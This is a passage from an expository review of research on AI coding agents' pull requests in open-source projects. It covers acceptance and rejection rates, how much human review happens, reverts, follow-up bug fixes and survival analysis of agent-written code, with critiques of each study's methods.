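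Claude Code's acceptance rate in this study is 83.8%, well above the 71.3% in AIDev, although both figures leave out open pull requests. The most likely reason is that the study's matching method required each Claude Code pull request to come from a developer who had also submitted human work to the same project. This favors established contributors over newcomers. The sample also dates from February to April 2025, when the product was new and its users were early adopters.

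### What rejection says about the agent

A pull request is rejected when a person or a program closes it without merging it. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) checked by hand how often the agent was at fault for a rejection. They started with closed agent pull requests in repositories with at least 500 stars, removed those on which only bots had commented, and read a sample of 353 rejections.

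They found an observable agent failure in 35.7%, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work. Another 31.2% had a cause in the project's workflow. For example, another pull request had already made the same change, or the developer had only been trying something out. In the remaining 33.1%, no comment or failed check indicated a reason.

The share of rejections that involve an observable failure varies by agent in a way that undermines the usual rankings. Devin's pull requests are rejected much more often than Codex's, but a smaller share of those rejections involve an observable failure. Multiplying each agent's rejection rate by this share gives a rough estimate of how often its closed pull requests failed visibly. Peralta and colleagues don't make this estimate themselves.

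| | Closed pull requests rejected | Rejections with an observable failure | Estimated failures among all closed pull requests | Same, if every unexplained rejection was a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 29.0% | 54 of 113 (47.8%) | 13.8% | 24.1% |
| Copilot | 41.3% | 19 of 57 (33.3%) | 13.8% | 29.0% |
| Devin | 46.4% | 37 of 153 (24.2%) | 11.2% | 25.5% |

Devin's rejection rate is 17 points higher than Codex's, but its estimated failure rate is slightly lower. With samples this small, the differences in the fourth column are well within the margin of error, so they are not evidence that any of the three fails more often than the others. The calculation also misses any failures in merged pull requests.

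Devin closes its own pull requests after seven days without activity, which is one reason so many of them are rejected. Nakashima and colleagues read 109 rejections for each of the five agents and 109 for humans, and inactivity explained 32.1% of Devin's rejections, compared with 2.8% of the human ones. Without the seven-day limit, many of these pull requests would presumably have stayed open, and Devin's acceptance rate among closed pull requests would have been higher with the same code.

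#### Silence and abandonment

Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 rejected pull requests, 38 of which were no longer accessible. The most common category was reviewer abandonment (228 cases, or 38%), followed by duplicates of other work (142) and failed builds or tests (99). Only 34 pull requests had an incorrect or incomplete implementation, and in 9 the agent did not follow a reviewer's instructions.

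Much of the apparent difference between this result and Peralta and colleagues' comes from how the two teams classify pull requests that got little human response. Ehsani and colleagues count a pull request as abandoned if it closed with no meaningful human interaction. Peralta and colleagues would classify many of these as unexplained, or as workflow if a bot had closed them for inactivity.

Some "abandoned" pull requests may never have had a reviewer, although the word also implies that one should have responded and didn't. Nakashima and colleagues describe contributors who opened a pull request and closed it the same day without discussion. Some of these were probably drafts that the developer looked at and discarded, perhaps because the code was bad or because the developer's plans had changed.

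Rejected human pull requests often lack an explanation too. Nakashima and colleagues found no explanation for 69.0% of agent rejections and 62.4% of human ones. For agents, the share ranged from 49.5% for Devin and Claude Code to 82.6% for Codex and Cursor. Watanabe and colleagues could not explain 59 of the 92 Claude Code rejections in their sample.

Reasons for rejection are often unclear even for bug fixes, which ought to be easier to judge because a fix either works or doesn't. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, read 306 rejected fixes from all the agents in AIDev except Codex and found no clear reason for 49.3%. Inactivity accounted for 17.3%, failed checks for 6.9% and an incorrect fix for 5.6%. In another 7.5%, the agent broke down or became unreachable. One developer closed a pull request because the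 Devin session seemed to have died. Such failures matter to users, but they are evidence of the service's reliability, not of how the model writes code.

Some rejections do reflect problems in the code. Ehsani and colleagues found that each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of a merge, so four failed checks would roughly halve the odds (0.85⁴ ≈ 0.52). To measure agent errors, researchers would do better to use check results and reviewers' comments than to count every closed pull request as a mistake.

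### Who looks at the code before a merge

Acceptance would be better evidence of quality if a person had examined each change first, but GitHub has no record of a human review for most agent pull requests. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that 61.4% of the 33,596 pull requests in the popular subset had no recorded review. Another 22.7% had reviews only from AI agents, and the remaining 15.9% had a visible contribution from a human reviewer.

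Rahman and colleagues report that 90.6% of the same pull requests have no review comments, which seems to contradict the 61.4%. They almost certainly counted only comments attached to particular lines of code, while Duma and colleagues appear to have included general discussion as well. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study by Haider and Zimmermann that found line comments on 3,177 agent pull requests, or 9.5% of the total, close to the 9.4% implied by Rahman and colleagues' figure.

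These numbers don't measure how many people read the code, because a maintainer can read a diff, decide it is fine and merge it without writing anything. In repositories that had both agent and human pull requests, Duma and colleagues found visible human participation in almost the same share of each, 30.1% for agents and 30.8% for humans. The overall figure of 15.9% is lower mainly because it includes many more repositories, some of which have little visible review.

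In the shared repositories, 25.9% of human comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on human pull requests. Excluding these instructions and commands to other automated tools, human reviewers left about 0.43 comments per agent pull request and 0.74 per human one. These counts still include one-word approvals and thanks, so they overstate how much criticism either group received.

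Acceptance rates don't measure how much discussion a pull request needed. Among pull requests that are discussed, those from agents may need more. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human code.

#### Does review raise the chance of a merge?

Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, found that having at least one review was the strongest predictor of a merge, after allowing for the agent and the size of the change. They suggest that reviewers spend their time on pull requests that look promising. The result may also be partly circular, because GitHub stores an approval as a review, so in a project that requires approval, every merged pull request has at least one.

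Acceptance also seems to depend on the kind of reviewer. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) covers 3,109 agent pull requests and reports a merge rate of 45.2% for those reviewed only by AI tools and 68.4% for those reviewed only by people. But a person is more likely to review a change that somebody wants, while an AI reviewer usually comments on whatever a project sends it, so the 23-point gap doesn't measure the effect of adding a human reviewer.

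#### Fast merges and self-merges

Decisions on agent pull requests can be very quick. According to Nachuma and Zibran, the median time to close or merge a pull request was under an hour for Codex, 9 hours for Devin and 13 hours for Copilot. The median human pull request in Watanabe and colleagues' sample also took about an hour to merge. A short, simple change may not need longer.

A fast merge is more worrying when the same person requested and merged the change. This must be common, because a developer with the right to merge can open a Codex pull request and accept it alone. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) gives some idea of who these developers are. In that study, 38% of review comments on Codex pull requests were on ones opened by an owner, member or collaborator of the repository. The share was 43% for Claude Code and 1% for Copilot, which opens pull requests from its own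 account. The study included only pull requests with a review thread, so it leaves out those that a developer merged alone and without discussion.

None of these studies counts self-merges, and counting them from account names would be misleading. When Toub assigned the JSON bug in dotnet/runtime to Copilot, reviewed the fix and merged it, GitHub recorded Copilot as the author and Toub as the person who merged. The same steps with Codex would appear as a developer merging their own work. A count based on accounts would therefore show many self-merges for Codex and Claude Code and almost none for Copilot, even if their users behaved the same way.

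#### Approval before the pull request exists

When Codex users revise an agent's work privately before opening a pull request, the public record doesn't include the first human decision about it. This can raise the agent's acceptance rate. Suppose that two equally good agents each make 100 attempts, of which 60 are good enough to merge. If the first agent publishes all 100, its acceptance rate is 60%. If users of the second agent privately discard 30 of the 40 bad attempts, its rate is 60 out of 70, or 86%, which is 26 points higher.

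Peralta and colleagues' sample of 364 merged pull requests fits this account. They found feedback that led the agent to revise its work, or commits added by a reviewer, in 29 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests but in only 1 of Codex's 167. Codex may have needed less help. Given how people use the two products, though, it more likely received much of its help before the pull request existed.

In 16 of those 49 Copilot pull requests, a reviewer added commits before the merge. These 16 count as accepted agent work even though a person wrote some of the code.

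### When maintainers review code without knowing who wrote it

A controlled experiment can remove some of these differences by giving every patch the same kind of review. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, describes one in *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). The experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source projects. An agent writes a patch for each, and an automated grader runs tests to check whether the patch works.

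METR recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and autumn 2025. The grader had passed 265 of these patches. They also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged years earlier. Nobody told them who had written each patch, though they may sometimes have guessed or recognized an old one.

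The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which had already been merged. Acceptance evidently depends on who reviews the code and when, as well as on the code itself. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model at 34% would score 50% of the human level. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24.2 points below their benchmark scores, compared with 34.9 points before it.

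Those two gaps determine the underlying averages. If *s* is the benchmark score and *m* is the unadjusted share of tasks that ended in an acceptable patch, then *s* − *m* = 34.9 and *s* − *m* / 0.68 = 24.2, so *m* ≈ 23% and *s* ≈ 58%. The maintainers would therefore have merged about 40% of the patches that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human patches.

The size of the gap is less certain than it looks, because the 68% comes from only 47 patches and METR's results leave out the uncertainty in that figure. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for it runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. However, the gap appeared in all three projects, and it would remain at either end of that range.

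Poor code quality was one common reason for rejection, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Other patches passed the tests but broke code elsewhere in the project or failed to solve the reported problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on quality than earlier Claude models, and GPT-5 did considerably worse than the recent Claude models.

METR's design was harder on the agents than ordinary code review in one respect and easier in others. The agents had a single attempt, whereas the human authors had revised most of their patches in response to feedback. But METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests and removed leftover debugging files from the patches before the review. The maintainers also had no automated checks to consult.

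METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the grader. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests taken from a pull request can be too strict, failing valid fixes that differ from the solution they were written for. METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 tasks and found a valid one for only one task. If that small sample is typical, overly strict tests explain very little of the gap.

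Projects merged 77% of the closed agent pull requests in AIDev's popular subset, nearly twice the share of passing patches that METR's maintainers accepted. The difference may be partly because the tasks were easier, and partly because developers asked for the changes, discarded the worst attempts and corrected the rest. Lighter review may also contribute, but acceptance rates alone can't show how much.

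## How often is merged agent code reverted or fixed?

Many agent pull requests receive little visible review, so developers find some faults only after the merge. They can then revert the change or write a follow-up fix. Revert counts show no consistent difference between agents and humans. Studies of bug fixes disagree. Some find that agent code needs about one and a half times as many fixes as human code, while others trace bugs back to their causes and find that agents cause no more than their share.

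### Reverts after a merge

Git's `revert` command undoes an earlier commit by creating a new one with the opposite changes. Unless the developer edits it, the new commit's message starts with the word "Revert", repeats the original title and gives the original commit's identifier. Researchers search for messages like this, so they miss cases where a developer deletes the bad lines by hand and writes "simplify parser". *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) uses this method and acknowledges that it misses "silent rewrites". Some tools also let developers undo a commit without a revert. Aider, for example, has an undo command that removes its latest commit from the developer's local history, so the history may not show the bad edit.

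Khosravani and Mockus compared revert rates for three agents in their census with the rates for human commits in the same projects.

| | Revert rate, agent commits | Revert rate, human commits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0.68 |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% | 0.18 |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% | 1.34 |

For Claude Code, the difference amounts to about five reverts per 1,000 commits. Khosravani and Mockus suggest that OpenHands has a higher rate because people often use it in new projects, where more commits are experimental. The human rates also vary a lot, from 0.90% to 1.6%, and OpenHands' 1.38% is lower than the human rate in Claude Code's projects. A project's habits may therefore matter as much as who wrote the code. Khosravani and Mockus don't explain how they linked each revert to the commit it undid, which makes these small differences harder to trust.

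Kraishan followed merged pull requests from AIDev for 90 days and reports much higher revert rates: 11.5% for humans, 6.1% for Codex and 14.5% for Devin. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate. The rates are high because Kraishan counted any revert that touched the file a pull request had changed most, even if the revert undid someone else's work.

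Codex's low rate may also reflect the projects it works in. Kraishan's human pull requests come from 810 repositories that contain 9,750 agent pull requests in total. The Codex rate is based on 17,756 pull requests, so at least 8,000 of them came from projects with no human pull requests in the comparison.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) compares agent and human code within the same projects, following individual lines in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. Reverts removed or changed agent lines at 1.42 times the human rate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.57 to 3.54. There were too few reverts to tell whether agent lines are reverted more or less often than human lines.

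### Reverts inside a pull request

Oukay, Begoug and colleagues (2026) report a different kind of revert in *When AI Code Doesn’t Stick*. Of 33,580 pull requests from five agents, 2.66% (about 890) contained at least one reverting commit. The share was 0.7% for Codex and 7.6% for Copilot.

Most of the reverted changes were probably steps that somebody undid before the merge, although the paper describes them as changes that people judged unsuitable "after integration". The count covers only the 86,315 commits in the pull requests themselves. A revert made after the merge would appear in a later commit or a new pull request, outside that set. The sample is also almost the same size as AIDev's popular subset, in which more than a quarter of pull requests were never merged and so could not be reverted afterwards. A few of the 890 may be pull requests that an agent opened to revert earlier merged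 work.

The gap between Codex and Copilot is what one would expect if these reverts mostly undo earlier steps in the same pull request. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) report in *Who Finishes the Job?* that the median merged pull request has four commits for Copilot and one for Codex. A pull request with a single commit has no earlier step to undo. Codex users may have discarded just as many bad attempts in private.

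Oukay and colleagues also read 500 of the reverting commits to find out why the code was reverted. The most common reasons were side effects and overengineering (22%), incorrect behaviour (22%), poor code quality (18%) and problems with dependencies (12%). If most of these reverts came before the merge, these were mostly mistakes that didn't reach the merged code.

### Follow-up fixes

Developers often repair a faulty change instead of reverting it. To count these repairs, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues started with 6,774 merged agent pull requests and 5,044 merged human ones from AIDev, all in repositories with at least 500 stars. For each, they looked for a later pull request that might have fixed it. A candidate had to meet four conditions:

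- It merged in the same repository within 30 days.
- AIDev's task labels classed it as a fix.
- It changed at least one of the same files.
- At least one shared file was something other than a changelog, a generated file or a list of dependency versions, since almost every pull request touches those.

The researchers excluded original pull requests with less than 30 days of later data, so the rest all had the same amount of time to receive a fix.

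A candidate can meet all four conditions and still be unrelated to the original change. Two of the researchers therefore read the same 50 pairs and judged independently whether the later pull request directly fixed something the earlier one had introduced. They agreed on 45 pairs, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

They used the 45 agreed pairs to develop an automated judge, based on Claude Opus 4.8, which classified the other 4,716 pairs. One researcher then labelled 100 new pairs to check it. The judge had classified 60 of these as direct fixes, and 54 of those classifications (90%) were correct. That rate was the same for agent and human merges.

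Of the 4,505 agent pull requests with a full 30 days of data, 22.9% had a candidate fix but only 4.5% had a verified one. A later bug fix in the same file is therefore weak evidence that a change was faulty.

The comparison with humans uses data up to 28 June 2025 for both groups. Verified fixes followed 74 of 2,012 agent merges (3.68%) and 95 of 4,063 human merges (2.34%), a difference of about 13 per 1,000. Comparing agents with humans within each of the 218 repositories that had both gives an odds ratio of 1.62 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The pooled odds ratio is almost the same (1.59), so differences between projects don't seem to explain the gap.

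Individual agents rank differently on fixes than on reverts.

| | Revert on the most-changed file within 90 days (Kraishan) | Verified fix within 30 days (Takerngsaksiri and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 3.2% |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Copilot | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% | 3.7% |

Codex has the lowest revert rate and the highest fix rate. Perhaps its users find it easier to ask for another change than to undo the last one. Claude Code's fix rate is based on only two fixes among 63 pull requests, so we can infer very little about that agent from it.

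Agent pull requests with more commits before the merge tended to need fixes more often afterwards. Within the same repository, and controlling for the number of files changed, a pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of a verified fix.

#### Who opens the fixes

The agent product that wrote the merged code also opened 69.6% of the 263 verified fixes to agent merges. People opened 27.4%, and other agents or bots opened 3.0%. For human merges, people opened 89.1% of the 110 fixes. A person may have told the agent to fix its earlier code, so the 69.6% is not evidence that agents notice their own mistakes.

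Agents also wrote most of the code in the fixes they opened. Excluding Codex, whose commits are rarely marked as its own, 76.4% of agent-opened fixes contained only agent commits, compared with 54.1% of merged agent pull requests overall.

#### Missing human fixes

A later pull request could count as a fix only if it was in AIDev, which weakens both the 1.62 and the 69.6%. The paper doesn't discuss this. AIDev aims to include all pull requests by its five agents, but its 6,618 human pull requests are only a sample. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found about 211,000 closed pull requests without a mark from those agents in just 489 Python repositories, over roughly a year. A fix opened by an agent is therefore likely to be in the data, while one opened by a person may well be missing. Because people open most of the fixes to human code, the missing fixes lower the human rate more than the agent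 rate.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the possible effect. Let *f* be the share of human-opened fixes that AIDev includes. If each missing fix belongs to a merge with no other fix, the corrected rates are

agent merges: 3.68% × (0.726 + 0.274 / *f*)

human merges: 2.34% × (0.109 + 0.891 / *f*)

| Human-opened fixes that AIDev includes | Agent merges with a fix | Human merges with a fix | Ratio |
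|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.7% | 2.3% | 1.57 |
| 80% | 3.9% | 2.9% | 1.37 |
| 50% | 4.7% | 4.4% | 1.06 |
| 40% | 5.2% | 5.5% | 0.95 |

The difference between agents and humans disappears if AIDev includes about 45% of human-opened fixes. If it includes 50%, the share of fixes opened by the same agent would fall from 69.6% to about 55%. Nobody has measured the percentage of human-opened fixes that AIDev includes (*f*), so the 1.62 figure is probably too high by an unknown amount.

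#### A comparison that includes every commit

Xia and Miller's study doesn't have this problem, because they collected every commit in their 182 repositories. They sorted commits by purpose, using the message and the types of file changed, and used a language model for unclear cases. After adjusting for repository and file type, bug-fixing commits changed or removed agent lines at 1.51 times the rate for human lines (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 2.16). Within 180 days of the merge, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. Agents made nearly half of the bug-fix changes to agent lines.

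The same study found that when agents had written a larger share of a project's code by the end of one month, a larger share of the next month's commits were corrective. Each additional 10 percentage points of agent code was associated with about 8% higher odds that a commit was corrective, or about 9% among human commits alone. The model controlled for the project and its number of commits but not for the calendar month, so part of this association could come from agent code and corrective commits both happening to increase over the same period.

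### Tracing a bug back to its cause

SZZ, a method named after its three inventors, works backwards from a bug fix. It finds a commit whose message mentions a bug or a fix. For each line that commit changed or deleted, SZZ looks up the earlier commit that last edited the line and labels it "bug-inducing". For the JSON bug in dotnet/runtime, SZZ would pick the commit that last edited the plain assignment Copilot replaced.

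SZZ makes predictable mistakes. It can attribute a bug to a commit that only reformatted the faulty line, and it cannot trace a bug whose fix only adds a missing check, because such a fix changes no old line.

Khosravani and Mockus used a simpler version for their census. Instead of tracing lines, they looked at the commit immediately before each human bug fix in the same file. They then calculated

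ratio = share of human bug fixes that come right after an agent's commit / agent's share of all commits in the project

A ratio of 1 means agent commits precede bug fixes as often as chance would predict. The ratios were 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider. If Claude Code made 10% of a project's commits, its commits would come right before 3.3% of the human bug fixes.

In a check on 357 pairs of a bug fix and a file, the shortcut and line-by-line SZZ agreed 99% of the time on whether an agent or a human was responsible for the bug. This is weak evidence for the shortcut, because the line-by-line method attributed the bug to an agent in only 1.1% of cases, or about four. A method that always attributed the bug to a human would also have agreed about 99% of the time.

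Khosravani and Mockus consider these ratios the weakest of their quality measures. Their archive is missing 15% to 46% of later commits, so the commit that appears to come just before a bug fix often isn't the one that directly preceded it.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used line-by-line SZZ to look for bug-inducing commits in 2,275 merged agent pull requests and the same number of human ones, matched by repository and by quarter of the project's agent use. In every quarter, a smaller share of agent pull requests than human ones contained such a commit, but the difference was statistically significant only in the fourth (*p* = 0.021), where it was very small.

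The agents' rate also fell between the second and third quarters. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that better models or more experienced reviewers could explain this. But people had less time to find bugs in the later pull requests.

The study used PyDriller, which is not very accurate at identifying the commits that introduced bugs. In an earlier test that the study cites, PyDriller found 67% of the known bug-inducing commits, and only 39% of the commits it flagged had introduced bugs.

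### Can the results be reconciled?

The studies cover different agents. Codex, Devin and Copilot account for about 90% of the pull requests in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' study, while the census measures Claude Code, Aider and OpenHands through their commits. Claude Code might write more reliable code than Codex, or developers might check its code more closely before committing. Xia and Miller also identified agents from commits but still found more bug fixes to agent code, so searching commits instead of pull requests isn't enough to reverse the result.

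Time matters more for the census, because most agent code is recent and has had less time to be fixed. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed every merge for the same 30 days, and Xia and Miller's statistical method allows for different lengths of follow-up. The census ratio isn't adjusted for time, so it can fall well below 1 even if agent code is just as buggy as human code.

A project might have 900 human commits, followed by a period with 50 human and 50 agent commits, so that agents made 5% of all commits. If 40% of human commits are bug fixes, the early period has 360 fixes, none of which can follow an agent commit, and the later period has 20. By chance, half of the later fixes follow an agent commit, which is 10 of all 380 fixes, or 2.63%. Dividing that by the agents' 5% share of commits gives a ratio of about 0.53. This example assumes that the census measured both shares over a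 project's whole history. The paper's total of over 60 million bug-fix commits suggests that it did.

The census also counts only bug fixes by humans. If agents make half of the fixes to their own code, as Xia and Miller's data suggest, and humans make nearly all the fixes to human code, then only about a third of the 20 recent human fixes would follow an agent commit. The ratio in the imaginary project would drop to about 0.35, close to the census's 0.33 for Claude Code. The census ratios are therefore compatible with agent code being as buggy as human code, or somewhat buggier.

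Neither explanation applies to Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, who drew both groups from the same period and did not limit the fixes to those made by humans. PyDriller's errors could hide part of a real difference. If its false alarms were equally common in both groups, a true ratio of 1.5 would appear as about 1.17. But such errors would not make agents look better than humans, and agents looked better in every quarter. The result may differ between languages, since the study covers only Python projects, or the true ratio may be smaller than 1.5.

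Some of the gap in Xia and Miller's study could also come from how agents describe their work. Khosravani and Mockus found bug-fix keywords in 55.4% of Claude Code's commits and 41.8% of human commits in the same projects. They attribute this to developers giving agents more repair work, but agents may also write "fix" where a person would write "update". Agents do much of the later editing of agent code, so routine edits to it could be miscounted as bug fixes more often than routine edits to human code. Xia and Miller's comparison is the best evidence that agent code needs more fixes, but its confidence interval starts at 1.06, so correcting for even a small bias of this kind could leave no clear difference.

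## Does agent-written code last as long as human code?

Several studies measure how long a line of merged code lasts before anyone changes it for any reason, not only to revert it or fix a bug. They respond to a worry that developers merge AI-written code quickly and soon replace it. The company GitClear analyzed about 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023 and reported that developers were reverting or updating a growing share of new lines within two weeks. However, GitClear couldn't identify AI-written code. As Robbes and colleagues point out, it compared the periods before and after Copilot's release.

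Studies that can identify agent code don't support the worry that it doesn't last as long as human code. Copilot's code seems to last longer than human code in the same projects. For the other agents, there is too little data or the result depends on the method.

### How survival analysis works

Survival analysis estimates how long it takes for something to happen. For a line of code, this is the time from when a project merges it to when a later commit changes or deletes it. Many lines are still unchanged when a study ends. Statisticians call these lines censored, because researchers know only that they lasted at least until then.

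Suppose that a study follows 100 lines, 40 of which entered the project only 30 days before the study ended. Ten of the older lines change on day 10 after their merge. On day 30 the 40 newer lines drop out, still unchanged, which leaves 50 under observation. Ten of those change on day 50. A raw count gives 80 unchanged lines out of 100, but this is too optimistic, because 40 lines never had the chance to reach day 50. The Kaplan–Meier estimate corrects for this by multiplying the share that survives each step:

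*S*(*t*) = product of (1 − *d* / *n*) over every time up to *t* at which lines change

Here *d* is the number of lines that change at that time and *n* is the number still unchanged and under observation just before it. In the example, the estimate is (1 − 10/100) × (1 − 10/50) = 72%.

Most studies compare two groups using Cox regression, which estimates a hazard ratio. The hazard is the rate at which untouched lines get their first change. If developers change 10 of every 10,000 untouched human lines on a given day, a hazard ratio of 1.5 means they change 15 of every 10,000 untouched agent lines, and a ratio of 0.8 means they change 8. A ratio above 1 means that agent code changes sooner.

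Agent code can have a larger share of unchanged lines than human code and still be changed at a higher rate. In Xia and Miller's data, 75.8% of agent lines and 65.6% of human lines were unchanged at the end, but the hazard ratio was 1.11, slightly worse for agents. Agent lines were newer on average, so they had less time to change. The hazard ratio accounts for age and compares lines only within the same project.

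### Why a long life can be a bad sign

A line of code may last because it works well or because nobody uses it. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers may avoid changing agent code because they find it hard to understand.

Code can also have a short life for harmless reasons. In the lingo.dev repository, the first change to 128 of Devin's lines came from a single commit that only restyled them to pass the project's automated checks. Most survival studies would count all 128 lines as changed.

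How long code lasts also depends on the kind of file it is in. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, the hazard was about 43% lower for lines in newly created files than for lines in existing files, and about 41% lower for lines in test files than for other lines. An agent that mostly adds new files and tests will therefore seem to write durable code.

### Four studies with different answers

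The table gives the results of four studies. Of these, *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) followed code for the shortest time, at most three weeks. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed every line for at least five months. The description of Popescu and colleagues' method comes from the summary in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*.

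| | What the study followed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Popescu and colleagues | Lines added by the first commit of each pull request | Human commits kept all their lines more often than commits by each of five agents, by small margins |
| Sawada and colleagues | 508 agent files and 508 human files from 100 repositories | Agent files had about half as many commits in their first month, and the gap later narrowed |
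| Xia and Miller | Every line added in 182 repositories over 13 months | Hazard ratio 1.11 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45); for corrective changes, 1.49 (1.05 to 2.12) |
| Rahman and colleagues | 648,959 lines in 215 repositories | Hazard ratio 0.83 (0.75 to 0.93) when each pull request counts equally |

Popescu and colleagues' measure depends on commit size. If each line independently has a 1% chance of changing, a 10-line commit stays fully intact 90% of the time and a 100-line commit only 37% of the time. An agent that makes larger commits would score worse even if its lines lasted just as long.

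The difference that Sawada and colleagues found appeared mostly early on. Over the whole study, agent files had 1,543 commits after creation and human files had 1,695, a gap of only 9%. Agent files also had fewer bug-fix commits (181 against 284). This seems to contradict Xia and Miller, who found a higher rate of corrective changes in agent code. Their result is better evidence about the agent's own code because they followed individual lines, whereas a bug fix in a file that an agent created may correct lines that a person added later.

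Projects also varied widely around Xia and Miller's average. Agent code survived less well relative to human code in projects that merged a larger share of pull requests without review, with the hazard ratio about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points. Still, this and five other project characteristics together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

In *Will It Survive?*, agent code's survival advantage over human code depends on weighting every pull request equally. When every line is weighted equally instead, the hazard ratio is 0.91 and no longer statistically significant.

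### How the method changes the result

In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab tested how much of this disagreement comes from the methods. They returned to the 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged pull requests had added to the 215 repositories, and varied nine choices:

- how to track a line
- which files to include
- whether to count lines, pull requests or blocks of code
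- what counts as a change
- how to infer the purpose of a change
- whether to compare code across all repositories or within each one
- how to calculate the uncertainty
- how long to follow the code
- how to identify who changed it

The study analyzed Devin separately from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code. It calls the other four agents "human-supervised" because a developer usually starts and reviews each task, although the data don't show how closely developers supervise them.

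#### A renamed file

Suppose an agent adds a 200-line file called parser.py, and a maintainer later renames it json_parser.py and rewrites four lines. A method that looks for each line at its original place, such as line 57 of parser.py, records 200 changes because that file no longer exists. A method that follows lines through renames and moves records only the four rewritten lines.

Tracking lines by position causes a similar error. When someone inserts a comment at the top of a file, every line below moves down and can be counted as changed. On the same sample of 276,314 lines, position tracking recorded changes to 64.5% of human lines, while identity tracking, which follows the line itself, recorded changes to 29.0%. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab checked about 300 lines by hand and estimated that 35.9% of the changes recorded by position tracking were real, compared with 98.7% for identity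 tracking. The false changes affected human code more than Devin's, so switching from identity to position tracking lowered Devin's hazard ratio from 1.29 to 0.99, though neither figure differs significantly from 1.

Third-party libraries and generated files cause an even larger distortion, because projects replace them in bulk. In this dataset, 96% of the lines in such files came from human pull requests, and most of those lines were in a single file. When these files were included, 46.5% of human lines changed, compared with 25.0% without them. Agent code then seemed to last far longer than human code, with a hazard ratio of about 0.38 instead of 0.9.

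#### One very large pull request

A single pull request to the pdfme project contains 36,537 lines, or 41.7% of Devin's lines in the study, and only 4.8% of the lines in that pull request changed. When every line counts equally, Devin's hazard ratio is 0.90, so its code seems to last slightly longer than human code. Without that pull request, the ratio is 1.42, so its code seems to change sooner than human code.

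The ratio is 1.19 when each pull request counts equally and 1.56 when each block of consecutive added lines counts equally. Of the four ratios, only the 1.56 is statistically significant. All of these ways of counting are valid, but giving pull requests equal weight most naturally measures how a typical contribution fares.

#### One deletion counted a thousand times

Developers often change many lines at once, so the lines aren't independent pieces of evidence. Suppose ten repositories each contain 1,000 agent lines and 1,000 human lines. In each repository, 100 human lines change. In nine of them, 100 agent lines change as well. In the tenth, a maintainer drops a feature and deletes all 1,000 agent lines with it.

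Overall, 19% of agent lines and 10% of human lines have changed, a difference of 9 percentage points. If every line is independent, the standard error of this difference (roughly, how far it would typically vary by chance) is

√(0.19 × 0.81 / 10,000 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 10,000) ≈ 0.5 points

The difference is about 18 times its standard error, which looks like overwhelming evidence that agent code is short-lived.

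But the evidence really consists of ten repositories. The difference is zero in nine of them and 90 points in the tenth. The average is still 9 points, but the standard error calculated from these ten values is also 9 points, so the difference is well within what chance could produce. This is the right result, because the whole difference comes from one maintainer's decision.

Clustering the standard errors by repository makes this kind of correction in a regression. Devin's hazard ratio is 0.90, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.88 to 0.91 when treating lines as independent and 0.43 to 1.89 when clustering by repository.

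### The results of 88 analyses

A specification curve shows the results of many reasonable combinations of analytical choices instead of just one. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* builds one by varying how it tracks lines, selects files, counts units, defines a change and compares repositories. It reports 44 analyses for Devin and 44 for the human-supervised agents. In each group, half compare code across all repositories and half within each repository.

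The table shows how many analyses found that agent code lasts longer than human code, how many found no significant difference, and how many found that agent code changes sooner.

| | Lines treated as independent: longer / no difference / sooner | Errors clustered by repository: longer / no difference / sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Human-supervised agents, across repositories | 21 / 0 / 1 | 13 / 9 / 0 |
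| Human-supervised agents, within repositories | 21 / 0 / 1 | 11 / 10 / 1 |
| Devin, across repositories | 5 / 2 / 15 | 1 / 18 / 3 |
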